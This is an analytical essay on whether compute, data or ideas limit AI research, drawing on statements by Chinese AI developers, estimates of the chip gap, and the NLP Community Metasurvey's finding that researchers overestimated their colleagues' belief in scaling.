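The companies' public statements about what they need tend to suit their finances. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". If so, the remaining work is mostly building data centres, for which OpenAI needs investors. Sutskever, whose start-up has far less hardware, says that the field needs new ideas. Either could be right, but outsiders can learn little from these statements because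 each is what they would expect from someone in the speaker's position.

Spending is somewhat better evidence, because a company that didn't think compute was scarce would have little reason to triple its compute budget in a year, as OpenAI is doing. But that budget covers serving customers as well as research, and a company with a billion users might buy chips mainly to serve them. Comparing spending on research compute alone with spending on research salaries would give much better evidence of what the company thinks its researchers lack.

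OpenAI has more than a million H100-equivalents of computing power but says it still lacks some of the knowledge it needs for at least one goal. In the account of its automated research that Fortune covered, it acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI systems that improve themselves without human help and remain aligned, meaning that they keep to their developers' intentions. This admission is especially credible because it brings OpenAI no obvious benefit.

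## How views differ between countries

Most of the evidence about what limits AI researchers comes from the United States. CSET invited only people with US affiliations to its survey, and just 20% of the respondents to the AAAI survey were from Asia. No published survey appears to have asked researchers in China, India or Africa to compare compute, data and people as limits on their work.

For China, the best substitute is what a handful of executives and senior researchers have said in long interviews and at public events. This group is much narrower than CSET's respondents because nearly all of its members build large language models, the work most likely to run short of chips.

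### What Chinese developers say they lack

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for building strong language models cheaply. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang described different limits for DeepSeek and for China's industry as a whole. Asked about raising funds, Liang said DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. Asked why Chinese companies so rarely innovate, Liang said they lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people.

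By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to compute. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites minutes of an investor meeting that July, in which Liang attributed all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. It had recently raised about $7.4 billion, but Liang said that even all of it would not pay to train a model as large as today's largest.

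Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported two days later that the company had suspended its next funding round. The suspension suggests the leak mattered to DeepSeek, but it doesn't verify the wording of the minutes. Liang was also asking investors for money, much of which would go on chips, so he had a reason to say that chips explain everything. The 2024 remark is better evidence on this point, because DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds then.

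Liang's remarks to the investors imply that DeepSeek needs new ideas as well as compute. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, he thinks the most important open problem is how to get a model to keep learning by itself, and he admits that the team doesn't yet know how to do this. He can still blame compute for the gap with the US, because if American companies haven't solved the problem either, it can't explain why they are ahead.

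Other Chinese developers discussed the gap at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, and ChinaTalk published an abridged translation as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, thought the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. Lin also stressed that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while serving customers took up most of Qwen's. Lin gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years, and called that optimistic.

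Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful and put less weight on hardware. Yao named chip production as a main bottleneck, especially lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. But Yao thought a bigger problem was that too few people in China make very risky bets. Once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams master it within months. Fewer people want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible.

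Some of this caution may come from a shortage of chips. A speculative idea that needs 2,000 chips for a month would take up a tenth of DeepSeek's stock but only about a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so DeepSeek has far more to lose if the idea fails. But compute probably isn't the whole explanation, because Yao praised DeepSeek for caring less about leaderboards than other Chinese companies do, even though DeepSeek has relatively few chips.

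Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), doubted that simply adding resources was worth the money. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), another translation of the summit's panel, Tang accepted that scaling still helps but asked whether going from 10 terabytes of data to 30 or 100 would be worth one or two billion dollars. Tang wanted companies to measure "intelligence efficiency", or how much a model improves per unit of investment.

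Otherwise, the panelists mostly mentioned data in connection with particular uses. Lin said Qwen didn't cover African languages because text in them was hard to collect. Yao said Tencent could learn from its own engineers' work, which is far more useful than the artificial coding examples start-ups pay people to write. Nobody on the panel described a general shortage of data as the main thing holding China back.

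### How large the chip gap is

Outside estimates support the claim that Chinese companies have much less compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

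The Horinger site's weakness is its chips, not electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei designs the chips, and they lag behind Nvidia's in performance and efficiency because of US export controls. Epoch AI expects the power for the site's computers to double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, while its computing capacity grows by only about 75%.

A 14-fold difference between two sites falls within Lin's range of 10 to 100, but it doesn't compare countries, because companies can spread their work over many smaller sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. That figure doesn't compare countries either, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also use its chips.

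The size of the gap also depends on the task. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) checked Liang's reported claim that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip. The claim is about right for running a finished model, where memory speed matters most, but for training a frontier model, one of Nvidia's newest chips does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's.

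A company with few chips could also be short of ideas worth testing, so its efforts to get more chips are better evidence than its small supply that chips are the binding constraint. *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". A company would be unlikely to take that legal risk if it already had enough chips.

Tang's remarks suggest that the gap in computing power between universities and companies may be smaller in China than in the US. Tang recalled that a couple of years earlier, many professors at Tsinghua University had no GPUs while companies had tens of thousands, and estimated that the gap was now perhaps tenfold. The estimate was offhand and seemed to include American universities, for which it looks far too low given the gap between OpenAI and Harvard's Kempner Institute. But a Chinese university would need only 2,000 good chips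 to come within a factor of ten of DeepSeek. If the gap is smaller in China, it may be mainly because Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones.

### Does scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Lin suggested that having little compute has advantages, because rich companies waste GPUs on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. But a shortage of chips limits how many new algorithms they can test. Lin's own team checked ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it didn't have enough compute to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. Small tests can miss methods that, like the transformer, help most at large scale. Scarcity therefore probably produces better versions of known methods more often than new methods, which is close to Yao's description of Chinese research.

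LongCat 2.0 is the best example of scarcity shaping a design. The delivery company Meituan says it trained this language model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. According to Ryan Cunningham, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, which cut the calculations needed for training by a factor of about 33. The model also stores common word patterns, so the chips can look them up instead of calculating them. Meituan arranged the chips in tightly connected groups, which it says made training about 30% faster.

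These measures made the training run possible, but Meituan's LongCat still performs well below the leading models, at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Ryan Cunningham estimates that training a somewhat larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's newest.

DeepSeek is a more famous example but a less convincing one. Its 2024 model V2 used a new form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to one another. This version needed only 5% to 13% of the usual memory. Liang says a young researcher came up with the idea out of personal interest, and a team then spent months making it work. DeepSeek already owned 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and anyone on its staff could use the training cluster without approval. A shortage of chips made the invention more valuable,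 but DeepSeek may have been able to develop it only because it had chips to spare for a researcher's untested idea.

Liang also estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. If Liang was right, a shortage of compute had not yet made the Chinese industry efficient by international standards.

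The 2026 minutes give a much more flattering figure, with DeepSeek believing it had achieved results comparable to those of leading US companies with about a twentieth of their computing power, while trailing them by 12 to 18 months. Followers need less compute anyway, because methods improve while they catch up. At the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues measured, a delay of 12 to 18 months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 to 4.7, and DeepSeek's own efficiency would account for the remaining factor of roughly four to seven. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the delay would reduce it by a factor of 10 to 32, which could explain the whole difference. This calculation is rough because it assumes that DeepSeek can learn the newer methods and that total computing power is a fair guide to what each model needed.

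Another explanation is access to American technology. Parekh (2026) argues in the newsletter post *AI* that Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips in other countries, and training on the outputs of American models. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, eases shortages of data and methods as well as compute, because the American company has already paid to develop the model that produces the examples.

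Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to restrict Chinese developers' access to compute, data and ideas. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months. This is shorter than DeepSeek's own July estimate of its lag, so the two estimates probably measure different things. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the loss of chips or of training data contributed more, because developers are losing access to both at once.

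### Chinese doubts and Asian forecasts

Informal impressions of a country's researchers can seem to contradict surveys. Some people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 knew Chinese research communities and said many researchers there doubt there will be an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that when the subject came up on Weibo, a Chinese social network, "people don't think it's possible". The professor added that Chinese AI companies care about applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

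The 2023 ESPAI survey seems to point the other way. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined did.

Both findings can be true, mainly because they concern different events. ESPAI's question was about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An intelligence explosion is only one way that could happen. A researcher could expect steady progress to produce such machines by 2040 and still think an explosion impossible. The professor also said that people on Weibo "think it's years ahead", which does not rule out 2040.

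The survey respondents and the Weibo users are also different groups. Asia includes India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries besides China, and ESPAI sorted respondents by where they had studied, not where they worked. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian. Suppose that a third of the Asian-educated respondents still worked in China and gave the same dates as respondents educated elsewhere, while the other two thirds gave dates 16.5 years earlier. The average difference would still be 11 years. The people who replied to the professor on Weibo may not have been researchers.

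The two-year gap between the survey and the interviews is a weaker explanation. Opinion can change quickly, and ESPAI's overall forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but Chinese researchers would have had to move in the opposite direction to become sceptics by 2025.

The survey is the better evidence of when researchers with an Asian education expected human-level AI, because many people answered the same question. It doesn't show what researchers in China think about self-improving AI. Comparing ESPAI respondents' answers about an intelligence explosion by the country where they work would be more direct evidence of that.

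At least some leading Chinese developers take self-improvement seriously. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek expects the path to AGI to include a self-evolving "singularity" stage. At the Beijing summit, Lin said that automated AI researchers might not need much ability to learn by themselves, because training models could become a standard process. But Liang and Lin are only two prominent people, and *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes Liang as unusual among China's technology leaders, so the professor may still be right about most companies.

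### Europe

The evidence on Europe is even thinner. Field and colleagues report that several European interviewees, especially from Germany and the United Kingdom, were similarly sceptical of an intelligence explosion. One doctoral student contrasted their views with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". But academics in the interviews were generally more sceptical, so a European academic's doubts may come from working at a university rather than living in Europe.

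Surveys provide little evidence on whether European and North American researchers differ. ESPAI's 11-year comparison combines the two regions, so it can't show a difference between them. The AAAI survey had only about 90 European respondents, and perhaps 30 to 50 of them answered the questions on any one subject. With 40 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

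The British surveys of computing facilities are more useful on resources, but they included no question on whether compute matters more than data or staff. An inexpensive first step would be to ask researchers in several countries CSET's question about a doubled budget. Analysts would need to sort the answers by subfield and employer as well as by country, because otherwise a country with many roboticists might seem to have a national shortage of data.

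## What NLP researchers believed and what they thought their colleagues believed

The professor who described opinion on Weibo was giving an impression of what colleagues believe, and so are most people who say what "the field" thinks about compute or scaling. A survey of NLP researchers measured how much this perceived opinion can differ from what those colleagues say when asked.

The NLP Community Metasurvey, run in May and June 2022, asked people whether they agreed with 32 contested statements and what share of the community they thought would agree (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*). Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but on average they guessed that 47% would.

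### How the survey worked

The survey was aimed at the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's scholarly society. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 belonged to this target group, or about 5% of it. The published results cover only these 327, of whom about 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry.

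For each statement, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral answer because the researchers wanted even people with only a slight preference to take a side. Those who couldn't could answer that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to say. The percentages below combine "agree" and "weakly agree", so a figure of 72% can include many people who were nearly undecided. They leave out people who took no side, who were fewer than a fifth of respondents on every statement.

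Respondents then guessed what percentage of the target group would agree, choosing from five equal ranges between 0–20% and 80–100%. Michael and colleagues treated each guess as the midpoint of its range and averaged the midpoints, so someone who correctly put a view with 17% support in the lowest range counted as guessing 10%. An average near 50% could mean that everyone chose the middle range, or that half chose the lowest and half the highest. Guesses about the scaling statement varied a great deal.

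### Scaling had less support than people thought

The table shows the statements most relevant to compute, data and ideas, in shortened form.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | −14 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% | −23 |
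| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% | −12 |
| Some important problems will need strong assumptions built in by experts | 51% | 37% | −14 |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will clearly draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | −19 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |

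The scaling statement was easy to reject. It allowed for any compute and data that could exist this century, but it limited methods to "established existing techniques" and covered "any important real-world problem or application". A researcher who thought scaling would solve nine important problems out of ten should have disagreed, so the 17% who agreed don't include everyone who thought compute mattered. A majority of the same respondents saw recent large models as significant steps towards AGI, so many probably thought scale helped a lot but wasn't enough.

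Michael and colleagues describe the statement as a strong version of Sutton's Bitter Lesson and conclude that the NLP community accepted the lesson much less than its members thought. The comparison may be a little unfair to Sutton, whose essay leaves room for new general methods.

The statement about too much focus on scale was about priorities, so a researcher could agree that too many people were working on larger models and still expect those models to keep improving. Some of the 72% who agreed may also have been objecting to the companies that build large models. Respondents who agreed with the statement tended to think that private firms had too much influence, and this was the strongest link between statements from different parts of the survey.

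Respondents greatly underestimated how many of them wanted to draw more on neighbouring sciences, such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science. Although 82% wanted this, only 11% chose the correct range of 80–100%. It is odd that so few researchers did this work when so many wanted it. Michael and colleagues suggest that the answers were partly wishful thinking, because few researchers know how to get useful results from another discipline. Some who wanted to do such work may also have avoided it because they expected reviewers to dislike it.

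### Where the next advances would come from

In one question with a different format, respondents chose the area they thought would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years, then ranked the options by how popular they expected each to be.

| Source of the most influential advances | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Problem formulation and task design | 33% |
| Hardware and data scaling | 27% |
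| Algorithmic improvements in machine learning | 19% |
| Data procurement and labelling practices | 18% |
| Other | 3% |

Problem formulation means deciding what a system should do and what counts as doing it well. For example, researchers can treat translation as converting one sentence at a time, or as producing a document that makes sense to a reader in another country. Only 12% of respondents expected problem formulation to be the most popular option, and on average they ranked it third. They expected hardware and data scaling to come first.

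The six-point lead over scaling could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The gap between the 33% who chose problem formulation and the 12% who expected it to be the most popular answer is much more reliable, although the researchers had to correct some of the rankings. A fifth of respondents ranked "other" as the most popular answer, probably because they had read the scale upside down. The researchers reversed those rankings and found that this did not change the main trends.

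These answers don't show whether respondents thought compute or data mattered more, because one option combined the two. Problem formulation is closest to ideas, though it isn't usually listed as an input to AI progress. Together with algorithms, it accounts for 52% of the answers. CSET's respondents that summer also had high hopes for better algorithms. CSET's list had no separate entry for problem formulation, so respondents who thought it was important may have counted it as algorithms.

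More respondents chose scaling as the main source of advances (27%) than thought it would be enough by itself (17%). So at least some must have expected scaling to contribute the most but not to be enough.

It would be hard to settle which group was right. ChatGPT came out five months after the survey closed, and supporters of every option could cite it as evidence. It was a large model, its developers trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it handled almost every language task as a conversation.

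### Optimists and pessimists about language models

Michael and colleagues also used rank correlations to check which views went together. These run from −1, when people who agree more with one statement always agree less with another, to 1, when agreement with both rises together. Respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and compute, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing.

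Those who agreed were more likely to see recent models as steps towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and to think that scaling would be enough (0.30). They were less likely to think that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38), that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35) or that it should draw more on other sciences (−0.30). Michael and colleagues call the people at either end language-model optimists and pessimists.

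These groups are loose, though. Even a correlation of 0.42 means that one answer can account for only 18% of the variation in the other (0.42 squared). The researchers also used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying scales that could summarise the many answers. The most important scale ran from enthusiasm for large models to opposition, but it explained only 11.7% of the variation, and it took 34 scales to explain 80%.

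Respondents may have overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling because they assumed that people who agreed on one question also agreed on others. Suppose a respondent knew that about half the field thought language models could understand language, and assumed that all of these people also believed in scaling. That respondent would guess that about half the field believed in scaling, close to the actual average guess of 47%. In fact, at most about a third of those who thought language models could understand language also believed in scaling. This is only a possible explanation, because the survey had no question about how people arrived at their guesses.

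Respondents' jobs, countries and other characteristics predicted their views even less well. The strongest of these correlations was −0.25, with respondents who worked in industry less likely to think that private firms had too much influence. Michael and colleagues conclude that views varied more within groups than between them.

However, a correlation this low can occur alongside a large gap between groups. Here, 82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% of people in industry. The correlation is low partly because industry researchers were a small share of the sample, and most people in both groups agreed.

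The gap between the United States and Europe was even larger. About 61% of respondents in the United States thought language models could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. This is one of the few direct comparisons between American and European researchers, and it fits informal reports of greater scepticism in Europe. But only about 75 respondents lived in Europe, and their views on whether models understand language don't show what they think limits progress.

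Women were also more likely than men to think linguistic structure would be necessary (65% compared with 42%). On average, respondents guessed that 38% of the whole community held this view, so their picture of the field seems to have been closer to men's views.

### How informal impressions go wrong

Researchers learn what their colleagues think from conversations, invited talks, panel discussions and social media. Each gives a biased sample, but the biases differ, and some explain the scaling error better than others.

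**Social media.** A few people write most of what everyone else reads. In the survey, 18% of respondents routinely posted about NLP on Twitter, while 58% followed the discussion but seldom posted. If supporters of a view make up a share p of the community and post k times as often as everyone else, their share of the posts is

$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}$$

If the 17% who believed in scaling posted five times as often as the rest, they would write 0.85/(0.85 + 0.83), or 51%, of the posts. A reader who treated the posts as a fair sample would think the community was evenly divided. If they posted 4.3 times as often, the same reader would arrive at 47%, which was the average guess.

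The factor of five is invented, but it can be roughly checked against the survey. Michael and colleagues compared respondents' Twitter habits with their answers, and no link involving Twitter made their list of the ten strongest demographic correlations, the weakest of which was 0.19. By a rough calculation, believers in scaling therefore made up no more than about a third of the routine posters. They would still have written half of the posts if they had posted twice as often as the other routine posters, which is quite plausible. Readers also saw posts by people outside the survey's target group, such as company executives.

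Well-known people can make a view seem common by attacking it as well as by defending it. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree* describes a Twitter debate about scaling in 2022, after DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could do many tasks. The article names two critics of relying on scale alone, Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Someone who repeatedly sees famous scientists argue against a position may reasonably assume that many other researchers hold it.

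People may also infer what researchers believe from what they build. The work that drew the most attention in 2022 was on very large models, and 86% of respondents expected industry to produce most of the next decade's most-cited papers. But a company can train a large model because it expects a better product, even if few of its researchers think scaling will solve everything.

Researchers tend to work with people who share their views, but this is a poor explanation of the scaling error, even though it can easily mislead an individual. If people mostly heard from others who agreed with them, the 83% who rejected the scaling statement should have guessed that few accepted it. Even if all of them had chosen the lowest range and everyone who accepted it had chosen the highest, the average guess would have been only about 24%.

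People who think they are outnumbered may keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer and discourages others who share it from speaking. This is consistent with respondents' underestimates of majority views. For example, 67% of respondents agreed that most published NLP research was "of dubious scientific value", but the average guess was 48%. By the same formula, critics would appear to make up 48% of the community if they spoke up a little less than half as often as everyone else. Michael and colleagues suggest that such critics may be less willing to speak in public, or that people hear them but think they are unrepresentative.

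Mistaken impressions of colleagues' views can affect which research gets done. In the first version of their paper, Michael and colleagues (2022) give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic because it seems unlikely to get past reviewers. Others may spend pages defending a claim they think is provocative when most of their readers already accept it.

### Did people just guess near 50%?

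A simpler explanation is that people who don't know the answer guess near the middle. They would then overestimate support for rare views and underestimate support for common ones, even if social media had no effect.

The data show a strong pull of this kind. On 12 of the 32 statements, at least 70% of respondents took the same side, and the average guess was closer to 50% than the true figure every time. For the 11 of these other than the scaling statement, the median guess was about 61% of the way from the true figure to 50%. The same pull on the scaling statement would give a guess of

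$$17 + 0.61 \times (50 - 17) \approx 37$$

This would account for about 20 points of the 30-point error. Even 20 is probably an overestimate, because the guesses on the other 11 statements may have reflected misconceptions as well as uncertainty. The same calculation for neighbouring sciences gives about 62%, while the actual guess was 53%.

A tendency to guess near 50% can't explain the errors about views that roughly half the field held. About half of respondents thought that linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions would be necessary, so a guess of 50% would have been about right, but the average guesses were 12 and 14 points too low. While 61% agreed that linguistics or cognitive science would inspire a leading system by 2030, the average guess was 42%, which was 19 points too low. Guessing near the middle could have lowered that average to 50%, but no further.

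A pull towards the middle alone would shrink the differences between views without changing their order, but respondents got the order wrong. Of the four statements on scaling, linguistic structure, expert-designed assumptions and inspiration from linguistics, they thought the scaling statement was the most popular, when it was by far the least popular.

Another possibility is that people expect strongly worded statements to attract little support. Four statements claimed that most recent research in some area was "on the wrong track". The average guesses for these were all between 35% and 38%, while actual agreement ranged from 37% to 50%. Respondents may have had a standard guess for harsh-sounding claims, which would help explain why they underestimated agreement that linguistic structure was "necessary". But the scaling statement was at least as strongly worded, so this habit should have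 lowered their guess for it too.

The respondents' guesses might also have been right about the whole target group, if the 327 who answered were unusual. Academics were probably overrepresented, and respondents may have pictured a community with more people from industry. That can't fully explain the low guess about neighbouring sciences, because about 85% of academics and 68% of industry researchers wanted to draw on them more, and no mixture of the two groups would bring agreement down to the guessed 53%. For the guess about scaling to be right, about 49% of the people who didn't answer would have had to agree, nearly three times the share among those who did. Respondents may well have differed from other researchers, but probably not by that much.

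These checks suggest that respondents overestimated support for scaling partly out of ordinary uncertainty and partly because they misjudged the field. They thought it was more enthusiastic about scale, and less interested in linguistics, than it was.

Some of the accurate guesses are weak evidence that respondents knew their colleagues' views. The average guess was within two points of the true figure on whether AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers, where 58% agreed, and on whether language models could understand language, where 51% agreed. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knows these issues are controversial, but respondents who knew nothing and guessed near the middle would have done about as well. The guesses on whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war are better evidence of knowledge, because the true figure, 36%, was further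 from the middle and the average guess was 37%.

More confident respondents were no better at guessing what the field thinks, either. The 5% who were "completely confident" had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, and those who were only "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points. This was the only statistically significant difference between the completely confident group and any other, and it is small. The completely confident group also had only about 15 members, so the result doesn't show that confidence makes people worse at guessing.

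### Philosophers made similar mistakes

The NLP survey copied an earlier survey of philosophers. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey on 30 philosophical questions and a "metasurvey" in which philosophers estimated the results. The main survey got answers from 931 faculty members at 99 leading departments, and 216 of them also completed the metasurvey.

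The philosophers' estimates were off by an average of 14.8 percentage points, less than the errors in the NLP survey. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the NLP researchers had to choose from five wide ranges. A researcher who knew that 17% supported scaling would still have counted as seven points off.

Most of the philosophers' errors also fit a tendency to guess too close to an even split. On 16 of the 30 questions, they correctly identified the majority view but underestimated its support by 4 to 21 percentage points. On three more, they expected a close result when one side had a large majority. For example, they expected an even split on whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, but 71% of those who chose a side thought so.

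As in NLP, some estimates were too far from the middle, so a pull towards the middle can't explain those errors. The philosophers estimated that 68% of their colleagues thought aesthetic value was subjective, but 46% did. On four questions, including this one, they were wrong about which view was most common.

On average, respondents to the philosophers' survey underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4 points. If they mainly heard from colleagues who agreed with them, they would be expected to do the opposite. The effect is small, and some of it may come from guessing near the middle, since most people hold majority views. Even so, it is evidence against like-minded contacts being the main source of error.

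Social media probably mattered much less to philosophers in 2009 than to NLP researchers in 2022. If so, a community can badly misjudge its own views without social media. Published work, teaching and conference talks may be enough to cause this, because some views get more attention there than others. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a field's "received wisdom" may rest on "what most people think most people think". A view could then shape a field for years after most people in it had stopped believing it, or before most had started to.

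Neither survey rewarded accurate guesses. Bourget and Chalmers write in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that they considered a prize for the best estimates but worried that it would encourage people to guess when they had no idea. Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each respondent. So some of the errors in both surveys may come from people who didn't think very hard.

### Does a surprising result point to the truth?

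People can sometimes find the right answer to a factual question by looking for the one that is more popular than the group expected. If a group is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, those who wrongly say yes will expect nearly everyone to agree, but those who know that the capital is Canberra may realise that many others will get it wrong. "No" will then get more votes than the group predicted, even if most people say yes.

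By this rule, the NLP survey would count against scaling. About 83% of those who took a side rejected the scaling statement, while the average guess implied that only 53% would. Problem formulation was also much more popular than respondents expected.

Michael and colleagues are right not to take these results as evidence of the truth. The method works when an informed minority knows the answer, and nobody in 2022 knew which techniques would be enough later in the century. Michael and colleagues note that the method has had mixed results for predictions. It also mostly favors the majority view here, because when people's guesses about their colleagues' views fall near the middle, almost every large majority is larger than expected.

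### Since 2022

No later survey appears to have asked AI researchers both what they think about scaling and what they think their colleagues believe. The AAAI survey found that 76% doubted scaling would lead to AGI, but nobody knows how many respondents thought they were in the minority.

The closest later study of the same community is *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), which combines interviews with an analysis of published NLP papers. The interviewees saw both recurring cycles and unprecedented changes in the field, including in its software and benchmark culture. The number of people publishing in NLP for the first time had also been growing exponentially since the mid-2010s. Newcomers have had less time to learn what their colleagues think in private, so they may rely more on prominent papers and posts. But in the philosophers' survey, younger respondents made somewhat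 better estimates, so inexperience doesn't always make people worse at judging what their field believes.

The 47% guess is too old to measure perceived opinion today. Language models have improved greatly since mid-2022, and both real and perceived support for scaling may have changed. The size of the error is still a reason to be cautious about claims not based on surveys, such as Goldberg's impression that most roboticists believe in traditional engineering. Goldberg knows robotics well, but the NLP researchers also knew their own field well. All of them had published in its main venues at least twice in three years.

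A repeat of the metasurvey could show much more about where the errors come from. Respondents could give an exact percentage rather than a range, and guess separately about academics and people at frontier companies. They could also say how often they discuss scaling in public. If believers posted several times as often as doubters, that would support the social media explanation. To test whether misjudging colleagues' views keeps people silent, the researchers could show a random half of respondents the 2022 results, then ask everyone how willing they would be to criticise scaling in a talk or a paper.

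## How far the surveys can be trusted

A survey is better evidence of what researchers think than one colleague's impression, but these surveys have faults. Most of the faults could reverse a lead of a few percentage points, and few could reverse a lead of 30.

### Who answers

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from papers at six venues and found email addresses for 92% of them. Excluding people whose emails failed, 18,459 could have replied, and 2,778 did, a response rate of 15%.

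Other surveys had lower response rates. The NLP Metasurvey's was about 5%, and if CSET wrote to every address it found, its 533 usable responses amount to less than 2%. The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* from University College London (UCL) (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which counts only the responses analysed. In a closer comparison, about 5% of those invited completed UCL's survey, while 14% of those invited to ESPAI reached its last question.

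In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its methods and calls the 15% response rate broadly typical or high. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. AI Impacts also paid respondents, sent several reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The vague invitation gave people little chance to take part because of their views on AI risk. It should also have reduced bias in the answers to the question about inputs, because researchers short of chips had no special reason to reply.

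Still, a response rate that is normal for surveys can allow a lot of bias. Suppose 15% of a group respond and 60% of them hold some view. If only 48% of the non-respondents held it, the whole group would be evenly split, so a 12-point difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to eliminate the majority. Bias is less likely to change the main result of CSET's question about a doubled budget, because about half of respondents would hire first and about a fifth would buy compute, a gap of roughly 30 points.

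Grace and colleagues tested for bias by looking up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded to ESPAI and 589 who had not. Some groups were clearly less willing to respond:

| Group | Chance of responding, relative to the overall rate |
| --- | --- |
| People working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| People in Asia | 84% |

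Grace and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract of the 2025 journal version that "most groups responded at similar rates". The *FAQ* discusses the gaps in response rate for women and for people who studied in Asia, but not the larger gap for industry.

Industry researchers' lower response rate probably has little effect on the overall results. Suppose they make up 30% of those invited, and half of them would name compute as their main limit, compared with 30% of everyone else. The true overall figure would be 36%. If industry researchers responded at 61% of the overall rate, they would make up about 18% of respondents, and the survey result would be 34%, an error of two points that would matter only if the leading answers were close.

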